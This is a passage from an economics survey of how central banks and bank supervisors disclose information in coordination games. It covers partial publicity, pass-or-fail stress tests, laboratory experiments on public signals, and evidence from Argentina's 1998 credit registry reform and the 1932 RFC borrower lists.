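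The bank's best estimate is the average of its two sources, which has an error variance of 0.5. It could instead publish only what it learned from its independent source, with an error variance of 1. With a = 0.5, the average squared error is 0.389 if the bank publishes its best estimate and 0.347 if it publishes only the less precise information from the independent source. Both people have already taken the article into account, so they count it twice when they use the best estimate. Half of the article's error remains no matter how they combine that estimate with their own signals.

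This result depends little on coordination. Even someone who cared only about the fundamentals would have a lower average squared error with the independent source (0.333) than with the combined estimate (0.375). Publishing nothing would leave the error at 0.5, so the example suggests explaining where an estimate comes from rather than staying silent. If the bank published its two sources separately, people could work out what was new to them, and the error would be 0.36, which is lower than with the combined estimate but slightly higher than with the independent source alone.

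Svensson replied that the bank's information would probably contain less of the shared error than the example assumes. If the bank surveyed people and averaged their signals, for instance, the survey would contain only half of the article's error, the same share as each person's own signal. Combining the survey with its independent source would then give the bank an estimate with an error variance of 0.2. People would follow this estimate completely, so the average squared error would also be 0.2, compared with 0.347 if the bank published the independent source alone. In general, publishing the best estimate is better than publishing only the independent source if the bank's first source contains less than about 80% of the article's error.

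Svensson's case seems closer to how central banks collect data, since they survey many firms and households. The other case is more plausible when officials and the public rely on the same few experts. Morris and Shin said that a reasonable value for the shared error was open to debate, and neither they nor Svensson estimated it from data.

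## Choosing whom to tell and in how much detail

In Morris and Shin's model, the authority chooses only how accurate its announcement is. A real authority can also brief a few journalists instead of the whole public, or publish a grade instead of the data behind it. Economists call the study of these choices information design. Kamenica (2019) contrasts it with mechanism design. An information designer chooses who knows what and takes the rules of the game as given, while a mechanism designer does the reverse.

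### Telling part of the population

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, keep the beauty contest but let the authority send its signal to only a share t of the population. Everyone else has only a private signal and follows it. A person who receives the authority's signal knows that it will influence only a share t of the actions she wants to match, so she gives it a weight of

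w = P / (P + (1 − at)Q)

Shrinking the audience therefore has the same effect on this weight as lowering the coordination weight from a to at. The recipients still benefit from the information, but they overreact to it less.

In the earlier example with a = 3/4, Q = 1 and P = 1/8, telling everyone raised the loss from 1 to 1.33. If only half the population receives the signal, the recipients give it a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.33. Their average squared error is 0.92, the others' is still 1, and the overall loss is 0.96. Cornand and Heinemann show that the best share to tell is

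best share = (P + Q) / (3aQ)

or everyone, if this comes to more than 1. The table gives results for a = 3/4 and Q = 1, where secrecy always produces a loss of 1.

| Public precision P | Best share to tell | Loss at that share | Loss if everyone is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 50% | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5/4 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Secrecy is never the best policy here, because a small enough audience hardly overreacts to the signal. The authority also has no reason to blur the signal, since more precision always helps if the audience is chosen well. Telling everyone is best whenever the public signal is at least twice as precise as a private one, whatever the value of a.

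Partial publicity can be best even when the public signal is as precise as a private one, so Svensson's objection to Morris and Shin does not rule it out. But at equal precision it reduces the loss only from 0.68 to 0.67, which would hardly justify the effort. The gains over full publication are large only when the public signal is poor, which Svensson thought unlikely for central banks. The case for partial publicity is weaker still if people reason little about each other's beliefs. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* considers people who expect others to use the public signal but not to overweight it. The best share in the table's first row then rises from 50% to about 87%, and partial publicity helps only if the public signal is less than about three quarters as precise as a private one.

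The argument also depends on the beauty contest's assumption that coordination has no value to society. In Angeletos and Pavan's investment model, firms give the public signal too little weight, so there is no overreaction to reduce by informing fewer of them.

An authority might instead send each person a slightly different version of its signal. Heinemann and Illing recommended this for currency attacks, where small private errors can remove the second equilibrium. Cornand and Heinemann point out that it would do little in the beauty contest. All the versions would contain the authority's mistake, and people who knew this would coordinate on them almost as they would on a single announcement.

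### Fairness and leaks

Central banks already have ways of reaching a limited audience. They can give a speech without publishing the text, brief a few journalists, release figures at irregular times or put them deep inside a website. Some charge for data, as the Bank of France does for certain regional and industry figures. These methods can work even if many people eventually see the information. A trader who finds a figure on an obscure web page will think other traders are less likely to have seen it than if it had been on the front page, so will rely on it less when predicting what they will do.

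Giving the signal to only some people can be unfair to the rest, and the average loss doesn't show how unfair because it leaves out the contest between people. In the example with P = 1/8, each person's full expected loss under secrecy is 0.25. If half the population gets the signal, the recipients' loss falls to 0.11 and everyone else's rises to 0.36, because the recipients can now predict the average action better and their gains in the contest are the others' losses. Those left out would even prefer full publication, under which everyone's loss would be 0.33. Choosing the recipients by a fair lottery would lower everyone's expected loss slightly from its level under secrecy, to 0.24, but a central bank with a list of favoured contacts doesn't choose them by lottery. Cornand and Heinemann expect that banks sure of being on the list might lobby for an audience smaller than the best one for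 society.

Cornand and Heinemann accept in *Can central banks talk too much* that an independent central bank in a democracy has to be accountable, and so cannot withhold the most important information from part of the public. This limits their proposal to less important information, or to cases such as bank supervision, where officials already speak to firms in confidence.

Recipients may also pass the information on. They have some reason not to, because each new recipient reduces their advantage, and Cornand and Heinemann find that no recipient would want the whole population to know. A recipient who did gain from telling more people would rather shift the signal toward her own planned action than pass it on accurately. Others should therefore trust a leak less than an official statement.

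But information can leak unintentionally, through press reports or visible trades. Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, add a second period in which the rest of the population receives a noisy version of the signal and then acts. The original recipients foresee this and rely on the signal more heavily. If public and private signals are equally precise and a is close to 1, it is best to tell 67% of the population when there are no leaks. That share falls to 38% if half the variance of the leaked version's error comes from the original signal, and to 28% if three quarters does.

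Leaks can help, because the people who receive them also learn something. If secrecy produces a loss of 1 in this example, the best policy without leaks produces a loss of 0.75. In Hüning and Meub's formula, the moderate leak lowers this to about 0.71 and the stronger one raises it to about 0.79. They also find that it may be best to keep a very imprecise signal secret if coordination matters enough and more than half of the leaked version's error variance comes from the original. The authority can then no longer keep the effective audience small enough.

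### Splitting an announcement

An authority can limit common knowledge without leaving anyone out by giving different information to different groups. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Optimal communication*, describe a trade-off between how precise information is and how far a group shares an understanding of it. They think this trade-off matters for central banks, accounting standards and even the design of language. In their model, as Trabelsi (2024) describes it in *Welfare fragmented information effects*, the central bank supplements its public information with n further signals, each sent to a different group.

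Trabelsi studies a version where each person has a private signal and a signal shared within her group. With n groups of equal size, a person shares her group's signal with only 1/n of the population, so she gives it the same weight as if the coordination weight were a/n rather than a. Splitting an announcement between two groups therefore brings the effective coordination weight below 1/2, so more precision can never do harm in the beauty contest.

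Suppose again that a = 3/4 and Q = 1, and that a ministry has two independent estimates, each with a precision of 1/8. Publishing both to everyone results in a loss of 1.25, which is worse than secrecy. Giving each half of the population a different estimate reduces the loss to 0.92. The ministry could do equally well by giving both estimates to 56% of the population, the share that minimizes the loss, but the other 44% would get neither.

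Splitting is difficult because the ministry needs two estimates with separate errors. If it has only one, both halves of the population will share its error. It could add separate noise for each group, but this would make both versions less accurate. Splitting is also less attractive if people lose by being far from each other as well as from the fundamentals. Trabelsi finds that, in this case, each of the n signals must be more than (1 − a/n)/(1 − a) times as precise as the single announcement they replace for splitting to help. With a = 0.5, this threshold is 1.5 for two groups and about 2 for a large number of groups.

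An authority can also divide its audience by accident. Hüning and Meub quote Morris and Shin's observation that the more an authority tries to communicate, the more likely some listeners are to miss part of it. A long report may therefore create less common knowledge than a one-word grade.

### A bank that passes or fails

A grade can also prevent a run by leaving out a distinction that lenders could use to coordinate their withdrawals. Suppose a supervisor examines a bank that is weak with probability 0.2, middling with probability 0.5 and strong with probability 0.3. Lenders who withdraw neither gain nor lose. Those who stay earn 2 if the bank survives and lose 1 if it fails. A weak bank fails whatever lenders do, a strong one survives even a run, and a middling one survives only if lenders stay. Lenders know all this but not which kind of bank it is.

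A middling bank can have two equilibria, one in which lenders stay and one in which they run, for the same reason as the investment game with a bonus for investing together. To rule out a run, the supervisor has to make staying worthwhile even for a lender who expects all the others to leave.

| Policy | What lenders learn | Value of staying if all others run | Chance that the bank is open to a run |
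|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | −0.1 | 100% |
| Full disclosure | Strong | 2 | 70% |
| | Middling or weak | −1 | |
| Pass or fail | Pass: middling or strong | 0.125 | 20% |
| | Fail: weak | −1 | |

With no disclosure, a lender who expects a run has a 0.3 chance of earning 2 and a 0.7 chance of losing 1, so staying is worth 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Full disclosure protects strong banks, but it also lets lenders see when a run on a middling bank would succeed. If middling and strong banks are both labelled only "pass", the chance that a passing bank is strong is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. Staying is then worth 0.375 × 2 − 0.625 × 1 = 0.125 even if everyone else runs, so nobody runs on a bank that passes. Since everyone stays, middling banks survive too, and lenders earn 2 at every bank that passes.

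The pass is convincing as long as a lender's expected gain from strong banks exceeds her expected loss from middling ones. She would earn 2 at a strong bank and lose 1 at a middling one, so if the probability that a bank is strong is 0.3, the supervisor can pass middling banks with a total probability of just under 0.6. Here that total is only 0.5, so all of them can pass. In a recession the chances might be 0.2 strong, 0.6 middling and 0.2 weak. The limit would then fall to just under 0.4, and the supervisor would have to fail more than a third of the middling banks to keep the pass convincing.

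As with constructive ambiguity, the benefit of a grade depends on how lenders would have behaved under full disclosure. If they would have stayed with a bank they knew to be middling, full disclosure would have done equally well. It would have done better if they could also have used the extra detail, for instance to lend less to banks with little capital. A grade is therefore a kind of insurance against panic, and is more valuable when panic is likely and lenders have little use for the details.

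### Designing for the worst equilibrium

The table compares policies by the worst outcome that can arise when each lender does the best she can. Galvão and Shalders base their two-message rule for central banks on the same test and prove that a third message never helps. Under any more detailed policy, there is a level of fundamentals below which the currency falls in the worst equilibrium. A two-message policy that uses this level as its dividing line does at least as well, because speculators who hear the good message then have no reason to attack.

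The central bank can do better by lowering the dividing line as far as it can without making an attack possible after the good message. With the line there, the bank prevents attacks even at some levels of fundamentals where the currency would have fallen if it had said nothing. Speculators benefit too, because they no longer pay for attacks that fail. Only the good message has to be vague. The central bank could publish everything it knows about fundamentals below the line without changing the result, just as a supervisor could publish the full accounts of a bank that fails.

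An authority may be able to send the same message by acting. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016), a policymaker commits to abandon a regime, such as a fixed exchange rate, whenever its fundamentals are below some threshold. People who see that the regime is still standing conclude that its fundamentals are better than they had thought, and are less likely to attack. Committing to give up some regimes can therefore raise the overall chance of survival. Similarly, a bank supervisor could close every weak bank, so that staying open would count as a pass. In the recession case, it would also have to close more than a third of the middling banks, although these could have survived if lenders had stayed.

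These results are harder to obtain when people have private information. A lender stays with a passing bank, whatever others do, only if she thinks the chance that it is strong is above one third. After the pass, that chance is 37.5%. A rumour that is 1.2 times as likely to reach her if the bank is middling as if it is strong lowers the chance to exactly one third, and a worse rumour could make her leave if she expects others to.

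Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, allow for such private information and again assume that people settle on the worst equilibrium for the designer. They find that the best policy leads everyone to take the same action. Each lender then knows what the others will do, though lenders may still disagree about how strong the bank is. In an earlier version, Inostroza and Pavan (2019) identify conditions under which the best public policy is a pass-or-fail test, and conditions under which stronger banks always do at least as well in it as weaker ones. Neither result holds in every case, so a supervisor would need to know something about its market before adopting such a test.

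Vague grades can help even when nobody fears a run. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, study banks that need to sell assets for at least a certain amount. Suppose a bank needs 10 to pay its debts, and its loans are worth 4, 8 or 12 with equal chances. If buyers know nothing about which loans are better, they pay the average of 8 and every bank falls short. Under full disclosure, only the bank with loans worth 12 can pay its debts. If the supervisor gives the two better banks the same passing grade, buyers pay 10 for the loans of either, and both banks can pay their debts. This is the Hirshleifer effect again, because full disclosure would destroy the insurance that the two banks provide for each other. If the average value were already 10 or more, the supervisor could protect all three banks by disclosing nothing.

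### Telling lenders different things

A designer who can send people separate messages can do more than one who must tell everyone the same thing. In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) ask what such a designer can guarantee even if people settle on the worst equilibrium. The designer puts people in an order, which may be random, and chooses messages so that each person wants to act even if only those before her do.

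Suppose a middling bank survives if at least half of its many lenders stay. The supervisor sends a few lenders messages that convince them the bank is so likely to be strong that they will stay whatever others do. Other lenders get messages that make them confident enough in those first lenders to stay too, and so on through a sequence of lenders. A lender who does not know her position in the sequence thinks there is an even chance that at least half of the lenders come before her. At a middling bank, staying is then worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With a public grade, she had to be willing to stay even if everyone else left, in which case she would lose 1 at a middling bank. Private messages could therefore protect every middling bank even in the recession case.

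*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) describes a scheme of this kind for a regime that falls if the number of attackers exceeds its strength. The designer tells some people the regime's true strength and others a slightly higher figure. In this model, the scheme works better than any public signal and can stop people from coordinating an attack in some cases where public signals are useless. Inostroza and Pavan likewise attribute the gains from telling investors different things to "dividing-and-conquering" the market.

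A bank supervisor seems unlikely to use such a scheme. Two lenders who compared their figures and found them different would know that the lower one was true. In the model, everyone understands the rule and allows for it, so nobody is fooled on average. Lenders who had received the higher figure might still feel that the supervisor had lied to them, and a court might agree.

### What the supervisor has to get right

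A pass-or-fail test protects middling banks only if the supervisor commits to it before seeing the results. Suppose the supervisor instead decides what to say afterwards, and can be vague but cannot lie. Lenders may then suspect that it would call a strong bank strong, and take a "pass" to mean a middling bank. Staying with a middling bank is worth −1 if the others run, so a run is possible. To protect a strong bank, the supervisor then has to call it strong, as the lenders suspected. Galvão and Shalders find the same problem in their currency model. Without commitment, the central bank reveals everything in the worst equilibrium, so it can no longer protect itself with a vague message.

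Other equilibria are possible, since lenders need not be so suspicious, but strong banks could cause the same problem. If a strong bank can prove its strength by publishing its accounts, perhaps to borrow more cheaply, lenders will infer that a bank that passes but doesn't publish is middling. The supervisor therefore has to bind strong banks, as well as itself, to disclose no more than a pass, or find some way to make strong banks content with one.

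The supervisor also has to know what lenders stand to gain and lose, because the margin in the example is small. Staying with a passing bank when everyone else runs is worth only 0.125. If staying with a surviving bank earns 1.5 instead of 2, that value falls to 0.375 × 1.5 − 0.625 = −0.06, and a run is possible again. A run also becomes possible if a failed bank costs lenders more than 1.2, or if a rival bank offers them 0.15 to move their money. A supervisor who is unsure of these figures can widen the margin by passing fewer middling banks. Passing only four fifths of them raises the value of staying with a passing bank to 0.29, but leaves the remaining fifth open to a run.

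Finally, lenders have to believe the grade. If they think the supervisor passes a share q of weak banks, a pass still protects a bank as long as 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.2q is positive, so q must be below one half. A pass can therefore work even if lenders have some doubt about the supervisor's honesty or competence. But if they suspect it of passing every weak bank, staying is worth −0.1, the same as when the supervisor said nothing. Closing weak banks instead of giving them a failing grade does not fully solve this problem, because lenders can see which banks have closed but not whether any of those still open are weak.

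## Laboratory tests of how people use public information

A pass-or-fail test for banks works as designed only if lenders correctly predict what other lenders will do. Economists can check assumptions like this in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs and the accuracy of every signal and can compare people's choices with the equilibrium.

### How much weight people give a public signal

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, ran a two-person version of the beauty contest with 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg. In each round, a computer paired people at random and drew a hidden number. Both partners saw one public signal, and each saw a private one. Every signal could be wrong by up to 10 in either direction. When *a* was 0.5, a participant earned 200 points minus the squared distances from her choice to the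 hidden number and to her partner's choice. Other rounds used different values of *a*, and later sessions added *a* = 0.75.

In this game, choosing an action close to a partner's helps both people, so there is no zero-sum contest as in Morris and Shin's model. The best action still follows the same rule, so the predicted weights are the same. The table gives the weights on the public signal that *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* reports for the second half of the rounds.

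| Coordination weight a | Equilibrium weight | Weight with level-2 reasoning | Average observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When only accuracy mattered, people correctly gave the private and public signals equal weight. As matching others became more important, they relied more on the public signal, but the increase was smaller than the equilibrium predicts. Thirty rounds of practice at a = 0.25 or a = 0.5 did not bring them closer to the equilibrium.

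The third column comes from a theory of limited reasoning. A level-1 person ignores the fact that her partner sees the same public signal, and weights each signal only by its accuracy. A level-2 person expects her partner to be level 1 and chooses the best reply. Each higher level is the best reply to the one below, and the levels converge to the equilibrium. Most of the averages lie between levels 1 and 2.

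Individual choices fit the theory less closely. In the main sessions with a = 0.5, about a quarter of participants were at level 1 and another quarter between levels 1 and 2. But 18% gave the private signal more weight than the public one, which no level predicts, and 14% gave the public signal more weight than the equilibrium does. Cornand and Heinemann also asked participants to guess their partners' estimates. The guesses showed that participants underestimated how much the public signal revealed about those estimates, which explains only some of the gap between their choices and the theory.

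In the game in the last row of the table, only matching counted, so people could have ignored their private signals. Pairs who saw only a public signal earned about 92 of a possible 100 points, and pairs who saw only private signals earned about 10. With both signals, pairs earned 77 when they played this game early in the session and 88 when they played it last. The private signals seem to have distracted people, at least until they had some practice.

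### When public information can still do harm

If people reason only to level 2, public information always helps in Morris and Shin's model, because they never double the weight that its accuracy justifies. A level-2 person multiplies the justified weight by

1 + a × (1 − justified weight)

which is always less than 2. In the earlier example with a = 3/4, Q = 1 and P = 1/8, she gives the public signal a weight of 0.19 instead of the equilibrium's 0.33. The loss is then 0.94, compared with 1 under silence and 1.33 in equilibrium.

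Publishing can be worse than silence once people reason one step further, to level 3, if a is above about 0.62 and private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the public one. At this level, the loss in the same example is 1.03.

Real groups contain a mixture of levels, so *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* also simulates groups with the mixtures that Cornand and Heinemann observed. More precise public information helped in every case, but this result depended largely on the participants whose weights did not fit the theory. Without them, more precise public information could do harm when a was above 0.75 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public one, which is still extreme.

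Limited reasoning weakens some arguments for secrecy, but not James and Lawler's case for acting on information without publishing it. Their case still holds at level 2, because it requires only that the weights people put on public and private information differ from the best ones for society.

A more serious difficulty is that Cornand and Heinemann's signals were all equally precise, while in theory public signals can do harm when they are much less precise than private ones. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015) varied the precision in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*. Their 108 participants, mainly students in Lyon, played in groups of six. In each round, they first estimated the hidden number and then chose an action in the beauty contest. Private signals could be wrong by up to 10, and public signals by up to 5, 10 or 20. The next table shows the theoretical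 weight on the public signal, followed by the observed weight.

| Largest public error | Estimate of the hidden number | Action, a = 0.85 | Action, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.09 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.48 |

People treated the signals as more alike in quality than they were. They gave a good public signal too little weight and a poor one too much, even when they were only estimating the number and had no reason to match anyone. In the beauty contest, they gave the poor public signal more weight than the equilibrium predicts, which is the opposite of what Cornand and Heinemann found.

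Baeriswyl and Cornand did not calculate the effect on welfare, but a rough calculation is possible. A public signal with errors of up to 20 has four times the error variance of a private signal with errors of up to 10. Someone who always gives the public signal a weight above 0.4 would therefore be more accurate if she ignored it. If everyone always used the observed average weight of 0.61, the average squared error would be 64% higher than with private signals alone. At a weight of 0.48, it would be 19% higher. The 19% increase is more surprising, because public information cannot do harm at a = 0.5 in Morris and Shin's model.

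The design may have exaggerated this result. Participants had to pick a point on a scale between their two signals, so anyone who clicked near the middle without much thought gave the poor signal far too much weight. Baeriswyl and Cornand reply that people often chose the ends of the scale. They conclude that it may be better not to publish inaccurate information at all. Their experiment supports this advice only when the public signal is clearly worse than what people already know.

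People may also care less about matching others when their own information is very good. *Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2020) tested a game in which the importance of matching others was not fixed in advance. In theory, people with a public signal should care only about coordination. Participants tended to behave this way, except when their private information was very precise compared with the public signal.

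### Two ways to reduce overreaction

Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, prove that giving an announcement to fewer people and giving it to everyone less clearly can have the same effect on the average weight people place on it and on welfare. The equivalence holds if people receive versions of the announcement that differ enough, although Cornand and Heinemann had argued that slightly different versions would do little in the beauty contest.

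Baeriswyl and Cornand tested both methods on 126 participants in groups of seven, with a = 0.85. In one treatment, everyone saw the public signal. In another, only five of the seven saw it, and the other two had to play their private signals. In a third, all seven saw the public signal with a separate error added for each person. When public and private signals were equally precise, each method should have cut the average weight on the public signal from 0.87 to 0.50. The observed weight fell from 0.68 to 0.48 with the smaller audience and to 0.50 with the added errors.

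Although the averages were close to the prediction, people who saw the public signal barely adjusted for the smaller audience. In theory, the five who saw it should have relied on it less because two others had not seen it, but they gave it a weight of 0.67, almost the same as when everyone saw it. The average fell mainly because two people had no public signal to follow. An authority that briefs a few journalists should therefore not expect them to treat the information more cautiously because others lack it.

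The added errors changed people's behaviour, but perhaps not through careful reasoning. Many participants chose the midpoint between their two signals. They did so just as often in groups with a less accurate public signal, where the predicted weight was only 0.43.

Restricting the signal to a smaller audience also made earnings very unequal. Participants who saw the signal earned 270 points per round on average, while those who did not lost 75. Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer vagueness for this reason, and because the press would probably pass on anything important that a central bank told a limited audience. Both methods lowered average earnings from 306 points to between 170 and 180. This does not refute the theory, because participants' earnings, unlike Morris and Shin's measure of welfare, rewarded choices that were close to one another.

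### Does clear information cause coordination to fail?

In theory, precise public information can be dangerous in games where a risky action succeeds only if enough people take it, because it can allow a second equilibrium in which everyone holds back. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, looked for this equilibrium by comparing groups who knew the fundamentals with groups who had only private signals. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

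In groups of 15, each person chose between a safe payoff, set at 20 or 50, and a risky one that varied between 10 and 90. The risky choice paid nothing unless enough people made it, and fewer were needed when its payoff was higher. In most sessions, a payoff of 40 required ten people and a payoff of 50 required eight. In 13 sessions everyone saw the risky payoff exactly, and in 12 each person saw a private signal that could be wrong by up to 10. The table shows the lowest payoff at which enough people usually made the risky choice in these sessions.

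| Safe payoff | Best cutoff for the group | Observed, common information | Observed, private signals | Predicted, private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 41.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 66.0 |

With common information, any cutoff between the safe payoff and 76 could be an equilibrium. With a cutoff of 76, people would take the risk only when one person was enough for success. No group's cutoff came close to 76. Common information made groups slightly more willing to take the risk, lowering the cutoff by about 2.5 points across all sessions. Cutoffs varied about as much between groups with common information as between groups with private signals, so common information did not make behaviour more erratic.

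A lower cutoff meant that participants coordinated successfully more often and earned more, but the same behaviour would mean more successful attacks on a currency that a central bank was defending. Heinemann and colleagues estimate that common information raised the probability of a successful attack by about three percentage points. In another experiment on speculative attacks, however, Cornand found that crises became rarer and more predictable when people received a public signal as well as private ones.

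Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found a stronger benefit from more accurate information. Two players each chose between a safe action and a risky one that, when fundamentals were middling, paid off only if both took it. Suppose the risky action costs 10. Both players gain from taking it together whenever fundamentals are above 10, but a player who sees even odds of the other taking it gains on average only above 20. In the theory of global games, players' cutoffs should approach 20 as their private signals become more accurate. Participants' cutoffs instead moved towards the lower level, which was better for both players.

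Participants' stated beliefs suggest why. With accurate signals, they overestimated the chance that the other player would take the risk, and with vague signals they underestimated it. They seem to have confused being sure about the fundamentals with being sure about what the other player would do. This fits Helland and colleagues' finding that vaguer information made people more cautious. Szkup and Trevino acknowledge that two people coordinate more easily than a large group, so they claim only that better information helps and do not predict how often people will succeed.

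People may use a simpler rule than the full theory requires. When all players are alike, the global-game method gives the same answer as assuming that the share of other players who take the risk is equally likely to be any value. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied games in which players differ and the two methods give different answers. He found that the simpler assumption predicted individual choices better.

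### Small stakes and many rehearsals

These experiments paid students roughly €15 to €25 for an hour or two, and a single mistake cost them very little. In Heinemann and colleagues' Frankfurt sessions with the cutoffs above, someone who took the risk and failed gave up a safe payoff worth at most 13 cents. A firm that could go bankrupt if others failed to invest might be much more cautious, and clear information might not make it as optimistic as it made the students.

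Participants in the experiments knew exactly how accurate their signals were, which firms and investors rarely do. Experience could make professionals better at judging accuracy, but it could also lead them to think further ahead about what others will do, and so rely more on public signals. The experiments also do not measure how strong complementarity is in real markets, because the experimenters chose its strength.

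Repetition probably helped groups avoid the worst equilibrium. Heinemann and colleagues' participants faced 80 decisions with each safe payoff, and after every ten they learned how many people had taken the risk. Groups that began with the safe payoff of 50 coordinated close to the best cutoff, and when they moved to the harder game, they used a cutoff about 5 points lower than groups that had begun with the harder game. Depositors who hear bad news about their bank may have no such history of success, and if they run, the bank may not survive long enough for them to try again.

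## Evidence from banks, lenders and supervisors

In June 2008, depositors ran on the American bank IndyMac immediately after Senator Charles Schumer released letters commenting on its health. They may have learned from the letters that the bank was weak, or they may have worried about what other depositors would do after reading them. Laboratory experiments can separate these motives, but only with small stakes. Outside the laboratory, economists need cases in which news became public but the people who acted on it learned nothing new about the fundamentals. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2009), in *Public Information and Coordination*, mention the IndyMac run and then study a case from Argentina that separates the two motives more clearly.

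### Argentina's credit registry

Every month, banks in Argentina told the central bank how much each customer owed them and how risky the customer was, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. Until 1998, other banks could see these records only if the customer's total debt exceeded $200,000 or a bank had rated the customer 3 or worse, because sending out records on every small borrower would have cost too much. In April 1998 the central bank announced that it would switch from magnetic tape to CD-ROMs and share the records of almost everyone, going back to January. This added 540,000 firms and individuals, who owed 11% of all bank debt.

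Because of delays, the records probably didn't reach banks until July. So for about three months, a bank that had rated a firm 2 knew that the firm's other lenders would soon find out about the rating, but it had learned nothing new about the firm.

Such a bank may still want to stop lending. Suppose two banks have lent to the same firm, and each can get 10 back by calling in its loan. If both keep lending, each expects to end up with 12. If only one does, the firm's business suffers and that bank expects 8. One bank has private doubts about the firm but thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will keep lending, so keeping its own loan is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2. When it hears that the other bank will see its rating of the firm, it lowers its estimate to 40%. Keeping the loan is now worth 9.6, less than the 10 it can get back, so it calls in the loan even though its opinion of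 the firm hasn't changed. Morris and Shin's survey of global games calls this extra reaction the publicity multiplier.

Hertzberg and colleagues compared firms that had owed between $175,000 and $200,000, whose records were about to become public, with firms that had owed between $200,000 and $225,000, whose records other banks could already see. The sample contained 1,006 borrowers rated 1 or 2. A 2 was a serious warning, since 27% of lending relationships rated 2 went into default within a year, compared with 6% of those rated 1. Banks gave a 1 more than 90% of the time, so that rating carried little information.

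In the month after the announcement, firms' debt to banks that had given them a 2 fell by about 15% relative to the comparison group. The fall was 19.8% in the final version of the study, according to Columbia Business School's *Study Reveals Implications of the Incentive to Coordinate Among Bank Lenders* (2012). Banks that had given the same firms a 1 did not significantly change their lending for two months, but their lending fell by 27% once they could see the other bank's rating. The debt of firms that borrowed from only one bank did not change significantly before or after publication.

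The most convincing part of this evidence is the difference between two banks lending to the same firm. If the firms had become weaker in May, or had wanted to borrow less, their debt to both banks should have fallen at the same time.

The announcement also pushed some firms into default, but the size of the effect is less certain. The 2009 draft reports that the monthly default rate among firms with a 2 rose by 13 to 16 percentage points, depending on the estimate. Columbia Business School describes the final result as slightly more than one firm in twenty.

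Banks did this damage mostly by refusing new loans. Large monthly falls in a firm's debt did not become more common, but large increases almost disappeared, so a firm that needed cash to make a payment could no longer count on its bank. Before the reform, the affected firms' debt grew by more than 41% in about one month out of twenty. Over the next three months, that 41% threshold fell by 30 to 40 percentage points.

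Nine months after the announcement, the average affected firm still owed about 10% less than it would have without the reform, even though most affected firms had never had a bad rating. All of this decline came from firms with several lenders. After a year, these firms were borrowing from about 10% fewer banks and getting more of their credit from their main bank. A firm with a single lender is safe from this kind of run, but it has to accept the terms that lender offers.

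Hertzberg and colleagues' model explains why even firms with clean records lost credit. When most firms are sound, lenders already expect good ratings, so publishing them provides little reassurance, but publishing a bad one can drive lenders away. The model also predicts that sharing ratings would increase lending if most firms were weak, because good ratings would then be the surprising ones. The Argentine result may therefore not apply to borrowers whom banks already distrust.

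Another possible explanation is that banks discovered debts that firms had hidden from them, but they couldn't have done so before the records came out. Banks might also have lost interest in lending because competitors would soon share whatever a bank learned about a customer, but that should have affected firms with one lender at least as much as firms with several. The objection to this second explanation is weaker because it assumes that firms with one lender would otherwise have reacted to the reform in the same way as the rest, which Hertzberg and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

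The fall in lending before publication is good evidence that banks respond to what they expect other banks to do, but much weaker evidence that publication did harm overall. The banks that gave a rating of 1 had been lending without knowing about another bank's doubts, and those doubts often proved correct. Much of their later withdrawal may have been a sensible response to bad news, and the other bank may have withdrawn earlier because it correctly expected this. Some of the firms that defaulted would have survived if both banks had kept lending, but others would have failed anyway, perhaps with larger debts. Hertzberg and colleagues say they cannot measure the net effect on welfare.

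Chile later reduced disclosure instead. In February 2012 its Congress passed a law that stopped credit bureaus from reporting certain defaults by people who had defaulted on less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total. *The equilibrium effects of asymmetric information* finds that deleting these records lowered welfare under various assumptions about how lenders set prices. Coordination probably mattered less there than in Argentina, because a person with a small debt, unlike a firm, seldom depends on several lenders all continuing to lend. Hiding the records therefore had little benefit to offset the loss of information.

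### The banks named in 1932

The US government set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation early in 1932 to lend to banks during the Depression and restore confidence in them. It lent in secret until August, when the Clerk of the House of Representatives unexpectedly began publishing partial lists of the borrowers. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors then withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them.

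Publishing a bank's name told depositors for the first time that it had needed emergency help, though it did not change how much the bank had borrowed or what its loans were worth. The United States had no federal deposit insurance at the time, and, as the economist James Butkiewicz notes, depositors lost some or all of their money when a bank failed. A cautious depositor would have had reason to withdraw her money even if she expected everyone else to keep theirs in the bank.

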